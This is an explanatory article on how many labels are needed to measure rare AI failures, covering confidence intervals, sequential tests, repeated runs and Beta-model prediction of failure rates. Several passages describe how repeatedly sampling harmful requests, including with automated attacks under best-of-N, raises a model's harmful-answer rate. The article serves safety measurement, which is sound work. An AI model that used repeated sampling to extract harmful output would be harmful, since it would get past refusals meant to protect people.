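# How many labels it takes to measure rare, top-ranked and worst-case AI outputs

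## What is being estimated and what a label costs

Developers test an AI system's safety by running it on a set of inputs and checking its outputs. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes such a test as measuring a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than its skill at a task. When failures are common, developers can have people read a few hundred responses and count the bad ones. This doesn't work when failures are rare. A language model (an AI system that writes text in reply to a prompt) may give a harmful answer once in 100,000 responses, so someone who reads 300 of them will almost certainly find none.

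Reading more outputs is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. A computer can produce 100,000 answers far faster than people can judge them. A *label* is a trusted verdict or score on one output, from a person or another expensive check, and a study's *label budget* is the number of labels it can afford. The number it needs depends a good deal on what it is estimating.

Rare failures matter because models give so many responses. If a model gives one million responses a day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, it will give one harmful response a day on average, an example also used in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). If the responses are independent, about 37% of days will pass without a failure, and some days will bring several. OpenAI has passed a billion users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI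 says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each of them received a single response a day, the same probability would mean about a thousand harmful responses daily. Evaluation sets, by contrast, typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025).

### Two sources of chance

A language model's response depends on chance in two ways. Nobody knows what the next user will type, and the model normally picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, using probabilities it has computed. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. So a "rare output" could be the answer a model always gives to a prompt that few people send, an answer it seldom gives to a common prompt, or some mixture of the two.

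Suppose a tester runs 1,000 prompts 100 times each on two models. On the first model, every prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each run. On the second, one prompt always fails and the other 999 never do. Both models should produce about 100 failures in 100,000 outputs, an overall failure rate of 0.1%. But on the second model, the tester could rerun the 999 good prompts any number of times and learn nothing about the bad one.

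Researchers often fix one source of randomness, either the prompt or the model's sampling, to study the other. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set the temperature to zero, so the model always picks the likeliest token and only the prompt varies. Angell and colleagues fix the prompt and vary the run. They gave several open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark for testing refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random runs per request, it had answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. Qwen2.5-7B's share rose from the same 1.6% to 63.9%, so a test with one response per request would have shown no difference between the two models.

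The distinction also applies to ordinary benchmarks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a model's score into data variance, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction variance, which comes from the model answering the same question differently. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the prediction variance.

### Five things one might want to know

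Some notation will help. Let X be a random prompt, Y the model's random response, and F(X, Y) a verdict that equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. For one fixed prompt x, the *per-prompt failure probability* is the chance of failure when the model runs again and again:

p(x) = Pr[F(x, Y) = 1]

Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability, and Angell and colleagues call it query risk.

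**Failure probability** is the average of p(x) over all the prompts the model might receive:

P = E[p(X)]

where E stands for the average, or expected value. This number means little without a stated distribution of prompts and a stated definition of failure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as draws from a larger population that nobody sees in full. That is the right way to read P as well: the tested prompts are of interest mainly for what they reveal about the untested ones.

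**An extreme quantile** is a threshold that only a small share of cases reach. For any score Z, the threshold Q(n) for the top one in n satisfies

Pr[Z ≥ Q(n)] = 1/n

Jones and colleagues apply this to per-prompt failure probabilities. Q(100) is the 99th percentile, which is roughly the failure probability to expect from the worst of 100 prompts, and Q(10,000) is the equivalent for 10,000 prompts.

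**The tail mean** answers a question that the quantile leaves open, namely how bad things are beyond the threshold. If L is the loss from an output, the tail mean for the worst share a of cases is

T(a) = E[L | L ≥ Q(1/a)]

with the quantile now taken over losses. People who manage financial risk know it as conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Where many cases tie at the threshold, one averages over just enough of them to make up the share. Suppose 100 of 100,000 outputs are failures with a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. The worst 1% is then 1,000 outputs containing all 100 failures, and the tail mean is 0.1. For the worst 0.1% it is 1.

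**The true value of best-of-n** concerns outputs that look unusually good. In best-of-n, a system generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, a cheap numerical rating that often comes from a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer). If Y* is the response it keeps and R is the score that a trusted check would give, the target is

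V(n) = E[R(X, Y*)]

The winner's own proxy score is a poor substitute for R, because picking the highest score favours responses that the proxy overrates.

**The maximum per-prompt failure probability** over N prompts is

M(N) = max{p(x₁), …, p(x_N)}

This is the target for someone worried about a single prompt that reliably causes a failure, since an attacker can send it repeatedly or pass it on. The two imaginary models above both have a failure probability of 0.1%, but the maximum is 0.1% for one and 100% for the other. M(N) is random, because a different set of N prompts would have a different maximum. It tends to be near the quantile Q(N) but can exceed it. When N is large and the probabilities vary smoothly from prompt to prompt, the chance that M(N) exceeds Q(N) is about 63%.

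### Oracles, judges and three budgets

An *oracle* is the source of the labels that a study treats as the truth. A *judge* is a cheap automatic scorer, usually a language model, that stands in for the oracle and makes mistakes. The oracle is often another model, though a panel of careful people would be preferable. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses OpenAI's GPT-5 as its oracle, at about 16 times the cost of its judge. In the StrongREJECT experiment, the oracle is a fine-tuned grading model that would be the judge in any study with human labels.

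Grader errors matter more when failures are rare. If a grader wrongly calls one harmless answer in 10,000 harmful, then over 10,000 runs of each request it will label at least one answer harmful for about 63% of requests, even if the model never misbehaves. The grader was probably more accurate than that on at least some models, since only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B ever drew a harmful verdict. Still, Angell and colleagues list the grader's errors as a limitation, and the 74.0% figure depends on the grader correctly labeling very large numbers of harmless answers.

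Every study of this kind spends from three budgets:

- the number of outputs that the model generates
- the number of outputs that a judge scores
- the number of outputs that an oracle labels

A method can reduce one of these without reducing another. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, a "failure" is the model producing a particular token, which a computer can check with almost no computation. They limit each estimation method to 65,536 (2¹⁶) model calls, and use about 4.3 billion random samples to establish the true probabilities. Angell and colleagues draw outputs from an altered model that misbehaves more often. They need 10 to 20 times fewer outputs than direct sampling, which draws from the unaltered model and counts failures, so their grader also reads fewer outputs. But no person labels anything in the main comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how many human labels the method would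 save.

Landesberg and Narayan start from the opposite situation, in which text is cheap to generate and expensive to grade properly. Their judge scores every output, and the oracle labels as few as 5% of them. Best-of-n multiplies the number of outputs to generate and score by n, but only the winner for each prompt needs a label.

The judge's scores also cost money. If an oracle label costs 16 times as much as a judge's score, judging 100,000 outputs costs as much as 6,250 labels, over six times the budget of a team that can afford only 1,000. If a label costs 1,000 times as much, the same job costs as much as 100 labels, a tenth of that budget. The ratio for human labels may well be closer to 1,000 to 1, especially where grading takes expertise, but it varies with the task and is worth working out before choosing a method.

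### Standard error, confidence interval and power

A different random sample would have given a different estimate. The *standard error* is the typical size of that variation. For a failure rate P estimated from n independent labels, it equals the square root of P(1 − P)/n, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Fewer labels make the interval wider. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a "recovery rate", which measures how well a judge chooses among candidate responses. With oracle labels for all 5,000 prompts, the 95% interval for this rate ran from 18.8% to 23.2%. With labels for a tenth of the prompts, it ran from 17.3% to 29.1%, 2.7 times as wide.

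These ranges can mislead. The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that such intervals suit benchmarks with thousands of examples but usually understate the uncertainty dramatically on small ones. The same problem occurs in large samples when failures are rare. If a study finds no failures in 2,000 outputs, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the failure rate is known to be exactly zero.

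An interval also accounts only for random sampling error, and a judge's errors are often systematic. When Landesberg and Narayan computed 95% intervals from raw judge scores, the intervals missed the oracle's value in all 50 repetitions. More judge scores would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong number.

*Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects a difference or a failure rate of a given size, if it exists. Wang works through the example of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. If two models are equally good and each solve about half the problems, a simple comparison of their scores would show a gap of 11 percentage points or more only about 5% of the time, which is the usual cutoff for treating a gap as more than chance. If the true gap were exactly 11 points, the measured gap would fall below that cutoff about half the time, so the power would be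 only 50%. Reaching the more customary 80% would take a true gap of 15 or 16 points. For a rare failure, power in its simplest form is the chance of seeing at least one.

### A running example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts 100 times each. Of the 100,000 outputs, 100 are true failures, though the researchers don't know this. A judge scores every output and flags 1,000, of which 80 are true failures. The budget covers 1,000 human labels.

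| | True failures | Harmless outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,980 | 99,000 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The judge's *sensitivity*, the share of true failures it catches, is 80%. Its *specificity*, the share of harmless outputs it lets pass, is 99.08%, so its false-positive rate is 0.92%. These rates are realistic. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's Claude assesses each of its own conversations for signs of misuse. On Claude Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The comparison is loose because those results were measured against another classifier's judgments rather than a person's.

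Even so, 92% of this judge's flags are false alarms, because harmless outputs outnumber failures by 999 to 1. A less specific judge would be close to useless here. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) simulates judges with specificities of 60% to 80%, for properties found in 10% to 90% of outputs. A judge with 80% specificity would produce 19,980 false alarms on the 100,000 outputs above.

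The label budget covers 1% of the outputs. If people label 1,000 outputs at random, they will find one failure on average, with roughly a 37% chance of finding none. If they label the 1,000 flagged outputs instead, they will find 80 failures and miss the other 20 among the 99,000 unread outputs, a rate of about one in 5,000.

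## How many randomly chosen labels a rare failure needs

Random labelling finds far fewer failures than reading the outputs the judge flags (one against 80 in the running example), but it lets testers estimate the failure rate without assuming anything about the judge, the model or how severe the worst outputs are. They only need to draw outputs independently from the distribution they care about and label them correctly. More sophisticated methods have to beat this baseline, and they usually do so by making further assumptions.

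### Counting failures, and finding none

Suppose a share P of outputs are failures and people label n outputs at random. The number of failures they find, K, follows the binomial distribution:

Pr[K = k] = C(n, k) × P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. The chance of finding no failures is (1 − P)^n, which is close to e^(−nP) when P is small. For the running example this gives the familiar 37%, and the chances of one, two, and three or more failures are 37%, 18% and 8%.

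The testers see K, though, and have to work back to P. If they find nothing, they can ask how high the failure rate could be before a clean result became a real surprise, say one with a 5% chance. Solving (1 − P)^n = 0.05 gives

P = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the *rule of three*, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. No failures in 1,000 labels gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3%. The pool of 100,000 outputs could then hold about 300 failures, three times the true number.

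The same equation can be solved for n to find how many outputs must be labeled to rule out a given failure rate, if none of the outputs is a failure. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 labels, 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995, and 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. One failure raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

A model also needs a failure rate far below the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit of 1 in 10,000, it will get through 29,956 labels without a failure only 22% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, it will still fail the test about a quarter of the time.

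Kaur applies this arithmetic to eight published evaluation suites. A perfect score on AdvBench, a set of 520 adversarial prompts, shows only that the failure rate on similar prompts is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would have a 59% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench and a 73% chance on StrongREJECT, which has 313 requests. Kaur also defends benchmarks as a test for more common harms. Seven of the eight suites are large enough to rule out a 1% failure rate, so a perfect score on one of them is strong evidence against harms that common.

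To measure how strong, Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the failure rate is P and that it is half of P. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

[(1 − P)/(1 − P/2)]^n

A tester who starts out thinking the two rates are equally likely gives the higher one a probability of 50%. A run on AdvBench with no failures lowers that to 7% when P is 1%, but only to 44% when P is 0.1%.

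All of this requires knowing the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which includes an audit of developers' published results, notes that a reported 0% doesn't establish that there were no failures unless the developer also gives the number of trials or the rounding rule. A rate of 0.4%, for example, rounds to 0%. And zero failures in 200 trials is compatible with a failure rate 500 times higher than zero failures in 100,000 trials.

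### Intervals at zero and one failure

The rule of three gives only an upper bound. Testers often want a lower bound too, and there are several ways to compute a range with both. These methods give similar ranges when there are many failures, but different ones when there are none or one.

The normal approximation is the textbook interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate. The Wilson interval contains every rate P that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, but it calculates the standard error from P, so the interval doesn't shrink to zero width when the observed rate is zero. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial formula directly. It excludes a rate if, at that rate, the chance of a count at least as low as the one observed, or the chance of one at least as high, is less than 2.5%. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution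 describing what the tester believed beforehand, and updates it using the labels. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, k failures in n labels give a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%.

For 1,000 labels, these are the 95% intervals:

| Method | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.096% to 0.296% |
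| Wilson | 0% to 0.383% | 0.018% to 0.564% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 0.368% | 0.003% to 0.556% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.003% to 0.368% | 0.024% to 0.555% |

The upper limits in the first column are closer to 3.7/n than 3/n because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The normal approximation gives false certainty when there are no failures, and its interval includes negative failure rates when there is one. The Bayesian interval excludes zero even when there are no failures, because it leaves out the lowest 2.5% of the posterior probability.

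When the data contain no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate depends a good deal on the prior. After 1,000 clean labels, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.30% with the uniform prior and about 0.19% with Jeffreys' prior, another standard default that puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%.

An interval's *coverage* is how often it contains the true value, which we can compute exactly for the running example. The normal interval covers the true rate of 0.1% only 63% of the time, mostly because it misses whenever the sample has no failures. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals cover it 92% of the time and Clopper–Pearson 98%. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals miss here when the sample has three or more failures, which makes them too high. That is safer than being too low.

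Simulations of small evaluations show the same pattern, but less strongly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* reports an experiment with simulated models whose true scores were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time. The shortfall is small partly because few of the simulated scores were close to zero, where the normal interval does worst.

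Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested confidence intervals at pass rates from 2% to 98% on samples of up to 100. The normal interval's coverage averaged 82.6% and fell to 16.6% in the worst case. That worst case is about what one would expect with ten labels and a 2% rate, since 82% of such samples contain no instance of the rare outcome. Wilson averaged 95.3% with a worst case of 90.8%. Clopper–Pearson averaged 97.6% with a worst case of 95.0%, but its intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson's. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the labelled data, did no better than the normal ones.

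Arawjo built these findings into evalstats, an open-source Python package that chooses an interval to suit the type of data and the sample size. It uses the Wilson interval for pass/fail results and reports no statistics on fewer than 15 items. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* also recommends Wilson or a Bayesian interval, because Clopper–Pearson is wider than it needs to be.

That advice is reasonable for accuracy scores. It is less convincing for a claim that a failure rate lies below some threshold, because such a claim depends on how often the interval's upper limit falls below the true rate. Clopper–Pearson guarantees that this happens at most 2.5% of the time, whatever the true rate. With zero or one failure in 1,000, the counts that matter here, its upper limit is also slightly lower than Wilson's. Neither set of simulations focused specifically on rates of 1 in 1,000 or below, so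 Clopper–Pearson is the better guide for rare failures.

### Measuring the rate instead of bounding it

Showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 is much cheaper than finding out what it is. Dividing the standard error, the square root of P(1 − P)/n, by P gives the relative standard error, r, and solving for n gives

n = (1 − P)/(P × r²) ≈ 1/(P × r²)

A relative standard error of 10% at a rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about a million labels. If each label takes one minute, that is more than eight years of full-time work for one person. The expected number of failures in the sample, nP, is about 1/r², so a relative standard error of 10% requires around 100 failures and one of 50% requires around four, however rare failures are. The running example has only one expected failure, so the standard error is as large as the rate itself.

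The formula requires P, which is what the testers are trying to learn. One way around this is to choose a number of failures in advance and label outputs until that many appear. If failure number k appears on label n, (k − 1)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate for any k of at least two. The more obvious estimate, k/n, is too high on average because the sample always ends on a failure. The drawback of this method is that the testers don't know beforehand how many labels they will need.

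### Comparing two models

When Anthropic describes a model as safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations. Supporting that comparison takes more labels than ruling out a given failure rate for one model, because both models' measurements are noisy.

With n labels per model and true failure rates P₁ and P₂, the standard error of the measured difference is the square root of [P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂)]/n. A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of that happening, the true gap has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, or 2.80 in all. Squaring 2.80 gives

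n ≈ 7.85 × [P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂)]/(P₁ − P₂)²

Detecting a doubling in failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 labels per model, or 47,000 in total. With that many labels, testers would find on average 24 failures from one model and 47 from the other, and they need counts of about that size to tell the two rates apart. If they split 1,000 labels evenly, they would find on average 0.5 failures from one model and 1 from the other, which is far too few to detect the difference.

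Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per model. The largest of the eight existing suites Kaur considers has 2,100 prompts and would detect the fall 59% of the time, even with a one-sided test that looks only for improvement. AdvBench would detect it 23% of the time. Kaur assumes these failure rates instead of measuring them, so the chances of detection reflect the suites' sizes, not their quality. A suite can be large enough to rule out a 1% failure rate but far too small to show that a new model has halved that rate.

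When a sample is small, even a large gap in observed failure rates can be due to chance. *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, found six safety failures in 72 cases under one set-up and one in 72 under the plain model. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points. A standard exact test gives a p-value of 0.116, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in nine if the two set-ups were equally safe. *PresenceBench* rightly presents the gap as a hypothesis to test. Even if the true rates matched the observed ones, a study would need roughly 150 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

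### Quantiles and tail means

The same calculation works when labels are scores instead of verdicts. Suppose people rate the severity of n random outputs. Each output has at most a 99% chance of scoring below the 99th percentile, so the chance that all n do is at most 0.99^n, which is just under 5% when n is 299. With 299 labels, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the 99th percentile is no higher than the worst score they saw. The label counts are the same as before because scoring at or above the 99th percentile can be treated as a failure with a rate of 1%. The 99.9th percentile likewise needs 2,995 labels.

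The bound holds for any distribution of scores, but it can be very loose, since the worst of 299 outputs may be far worse than the 99th percentile. With 473 labels, testers can use the second-highest score as the bound instead.

A weaker claim takes fewer labels. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, study the chance that a new draw lands between two ranked values of an earlier sample. For continuous scores, this chance doesn't depend on the distribution. A one-sided range that covers the next draw with probability 1 − a needs a sample of at least 1/a − 1. After 99 labels, there is a 1% chance that the next output will be worse than all of them. That 1% is an average over all the samples of 99 that the testers might have drawn. In about 37% of those samples, the highest score is below the 99th percentile, and the testers can't tell whether theirs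 is one of them. The extra 200 labels reduce that 37% to 5%.

If losses have no upper limit, however, no number of labels can bound the tail mean without a further assumption. For example, suppose one model's losses all lie between 0 and 1, and a second model is identical except that 1 output in 100,000 has a loss of one million. The tail mean for the worst 1% is at most 1 for the first model and at least 1,000 for the second. But 1,000 random labels have a 99% chance of missing every extreme loss, in which case the two models' samples look the same. More labels don't solve the problem, because the extreme losses could always be rarer and proportionately larger.

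A cap on the loss fixes this. Suppose no loss can exceed M and 1,000 labels all show a loss of zero. By the rule of three, at most 0.3% of outputs have any loss, with 95% confidence. The tail mean for the worst 1% is then at most 0.3M. For the worst 0.1%, the bound is M, which already follows from the cap. A severity scale from 1 to 10 has a built-in cap, but its top category may include outcomes that differ greatly in severity. Without a cap, testers have to assume something about how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger, as extreme-value methods do.

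### Stopping when the result looks good

All the numbers so far assume that the testers chose n, or the number of failures to wait for, before they began. In practice, people look at results as they come in and may be tempted to stop when the results suit them.

A team that wants to rule out a failure rate of 0.1% might plan 2,995 labels, find one failure, and continue to about 4,740, the number at which one failure would have been acceptable. If it finds a second, it continues to about 6,300, and so on up to four failures in about 9,150 labels. Each of these bounds is correct for a team that planned on it from the start. But if the true rate is exactly 0.1%, a team that keeps extending its sample this way has about a 12% chance of declaring the model safe, instead of 5%. With unlimited extensions, it would be certain to declare the model safe eventually. Discarding a bad sample and starting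 again is worse, since ten attempts at a 5% risk give a 40% chance of a false pass.

The simplest fix is to plan the looks in advance and split the 5% among them. With five looks at 1% each, an evaluator can declare success at the first look only after 4,603 clean labels instead of 2,995.

A sequential test lets the team check the results after every label. The classic version, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, tracks a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the labels so far under an acceptable failure rate divided by their probability under an unacceptable one. Suppose these rates are 0.01% and 0.1%. The ratio starts at 1. Each harmless output multiplies it by 0.9999/0.999, a rise of about 0.09%, and each failure divides it by ten. The team declares the rate to be below 0.1% if the ratio reaches 20. If the true rate is 0.1% or higher, the chance of the ratio ever reaching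 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks and whenever it stops. This follows from Ville's inequality.

A run with no failures reaches 20 after 3,327 labels, 11% more than the fixed plan, and each failure adds another 2,557. If the model's true failure rate is 0.01%, the test needs about 4,500 labels on average. The extra labels keep a single failure from ruining the study. The team must choose the two rates before it sees any data. A poor choice of the acceptable rate increases the number of labels needed but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

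### Label counts by rate and aim

The table gives the number of random labels needed for each aim at four failure rates. Each count is roughly a constant divided by P, so a failure ten times rarer needs about ten times as many labels. The counts assume that outputs are independent and verdicts are correct. Repeated runs of one prompt or errors by the judge can raise the number needed.

| Aim | P = 1% | P = 0.1% | P = 0.01% | P = 0.001% |
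|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out rate P with 95% confidence, no failures found | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The same, in a plan that allows one failure | 473 | 4,740 | 47,400 | 474,000 |
| Estimate P with a relative standard error of 50% | 396 | 3,996 | 39,996 | 399,996 |
| Estimate P with a relative standard error of 10% | 9,900 | 99,900 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Detect a doubling from P to 2P with 80% power (labels per model) | 2,300 | 23,500 | 235,000 | 2.35 million |

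## Dividing samples between prompts and repeated runs

The label counts above assume independent outputs, but the 100,000 outputs in the running example come from only 1,000 prompts. When one run of a prompt fails, another run of the same prompt is more likely to fail. Testers therefore learn less about the overall failure rate from 100 runs of one prompt than from one run each of 100 prompts.

### What a repeated run is worth

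Suppose testers run m prompts k times each. The variance of the failure rate they measure is

(V + W/k)/m

where V is Wang's data variance, here the variance of the per-prompt failure probability p(x), and W is the prediction variance, the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)). Extra prompts shrink both terms, but extra runs shrink only W/k.

V and W always add up to P(1 − P). The *within-prompt correlation* is V's share of that total:

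ρ = V/[P(1 − P)]

Compared with mk independent outputs, the variance is larger by a factor of

D = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ

Statisticians call D the *design effect*. Dividing the number of outputs by D gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent outputs that would give the same precision. With a correlation of 0.1 and 100 runs per prompt, D is 10.9, so the 100,000 outputs have an effective sample size of about 9,200. The standard error on a failure rate of 0.1% grows from 0.01 to 0.033 percentage points. More runs per prompt would barely help, because the effective sample size for 1,000 prompts with this correlation can never exceed 1,000/0.1, or 10,000.

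Labels are less informative when more of the labelled outputs share a prompt. If a team labels 100 outputs from each of ten prompts, its 1,000 labels are only as informative as 92 labels from different prompts. Labelling one output from each of the 1,000 prompts avoids this loss.

Correlations can be far higher than 0.1. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model's five runs either all passed or all failed on about 80% of the problems. For a claim about new problems, an interval that treated all the runs as independent was about half as wide as it should have been. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the correct interval by only 14% for the median model. The study used a temperature of 0.3, and a higher one would probably make repeated runs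 less alike.

The same arithmetic applies when testers ask a judge to rate one item repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. It also applies to prompts that share a template, as when a safety team rewords ten seed prompts to make 100. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) found that the standard deviation of the score on 100 maths problems was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates.

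### What repeats reveal

Repeated runs are better for finding which prompts can fail at all. Angell and colleagues used them this way on their 313 harmful requests. They set the temperature to 1.0 for the random runs and counted a response as harmful if the grading model gave it at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Requests answered harmfully, one response with the likeliest tokens | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 random runs |
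|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In the right-hand column, a request counts if even one of its 10,000 answers is harmful, so the column isn't a failure rate. The columns also differ in how the model picks its tokens, so some of the increase may come from the higher temperature.

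The ranking of two models can depend on the number of runs per prompt. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 runs per request. For example, suppose one model fails half the time on 10% of prompts and never on the rest, while another has a 0.1% chance of failing on each run of any prompt. The expected share of prompts with at least one failure is 5% for the first model and 0.1% for the second after one run per prompt, but 10% and 63% after 1,000 runs.

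The overall failure rate can stay nearly the same while more runs reveal many more prompts that sometimes fail. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, five times each and then 150 times each in a separate batch. Qwen 2.5 7B's failure rate was 7.50% with five runs per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts with at least one failure roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the rate was 0.63% both times, while the number of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290.

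In *accelerated prompt stress testing*, testers run the same prompts many times at several temperatures and estimate the chance of failure per run. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, borrowed the idea from engineers who expose electronics to extra heat or voltage so that weak parts fail sooner. Broadwater used about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories and found that models with similar scores on a few runs could have substantially different failure rates over many runs. A rate measured at a temperature of 0.8 applies only at that temperature unless the testers also know how failures vary with temperature. And with 90 prompts and a correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same prompt, even unlimited runs give no more information about other prompts than 900 independent outputs would.

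### Predicting many attempts from few

Testers can use a modest number of runs to predict how many prompts would fail after many more. The share of prompts with at least one failure in k attempts is

A(k) = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k]

This depends on how p varies across prompts, and a common assumption is that it follows a Beta distribution, with a density proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

The mean is α/(α + β), and the within-prompt correlation is 1/(α + β + 1). Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^k simply adds k to β, so the share of prompts that haven't failed has an exact formula:

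1 − A(k) = Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + k)/[Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + k)]

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. When k is large, Γ(β + k)/Γ(α + β + k) is close to k^(−α), which gives a power law:

1 − A(k) ≈ C × k^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

If α is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts divides the share of prompts without a failure by 10^0.4, or about 2.5.

Any one prompt's chance of surviving k attempts falls exponentially, but the average over prompts follows a power law because prompts with a high p fail early, and those that remain after k attempts mostly have a p below about 1/k. Under the Beta model, the share of prompts with a p that low is roughly proportional to (1/k)^α. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that, under mild conditions, the power law holds if and only if the density of p behaves like a power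 of p near zero.

In the running example, a failure rate of 0.1% and a correlation of 0.1 give α = 0.009 and β = 8.991. The 100 failures would then come from only about 23 of the 1,000 prompts. This clustering also makes finding no failures weaker evidence that the failure rate is low. A model with this failure rate would have a 5% chance of showing no failures in 3,000 independent outputs, but a 50% chance if those outputs came from running each of 30 prompts 100 times.

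Testers can estimate α and β by choosing the values that make the observed number of failures on each prompt most likely. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that this gave better predictions than estimating α by plotting A(k) for small k on logarithmic axes and extending a straight line. The straight line works badly because the same runs determine every point on it, and some points are much noisier than others. On their data, extending the line often gave shares above 100%.

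Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested a similar method on 159 harmful requests. ("Best-of-N" here means that one harmful answer in N attempts counts as a success for the attacker.) They combined three automated attacks, two models and two judges, and ran each request 10,000 times per combination to establish the truth. They then estimated α from 100 runs per request and predicted the share that would fail within N attempts:

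A(N) ≈ 1 − [1 − A(100)] × (100/N)^α

For 1,000 attempts, the average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treated each request's observed failure rate as its true probability, was off by 12.04 points. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations, and most of the remaining errors were underestimates.

As a rough check on other data, α and β can be chosen to match the five-run results from Broadwater and Broadwater. This gives correlations of about 0.6 for Qwen and 0.5 for Gemma, so a correlation of 0.1 may be optimistic for safety tests, at least at the temperature of 0.2 used in those tests. The fitted model predicts that 26% of prompts would fail at least once in 150 runs on Qwen and 3.7% on Gemma, compared with actual shares of 27% and 5.1%.

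### The prompts that never failed

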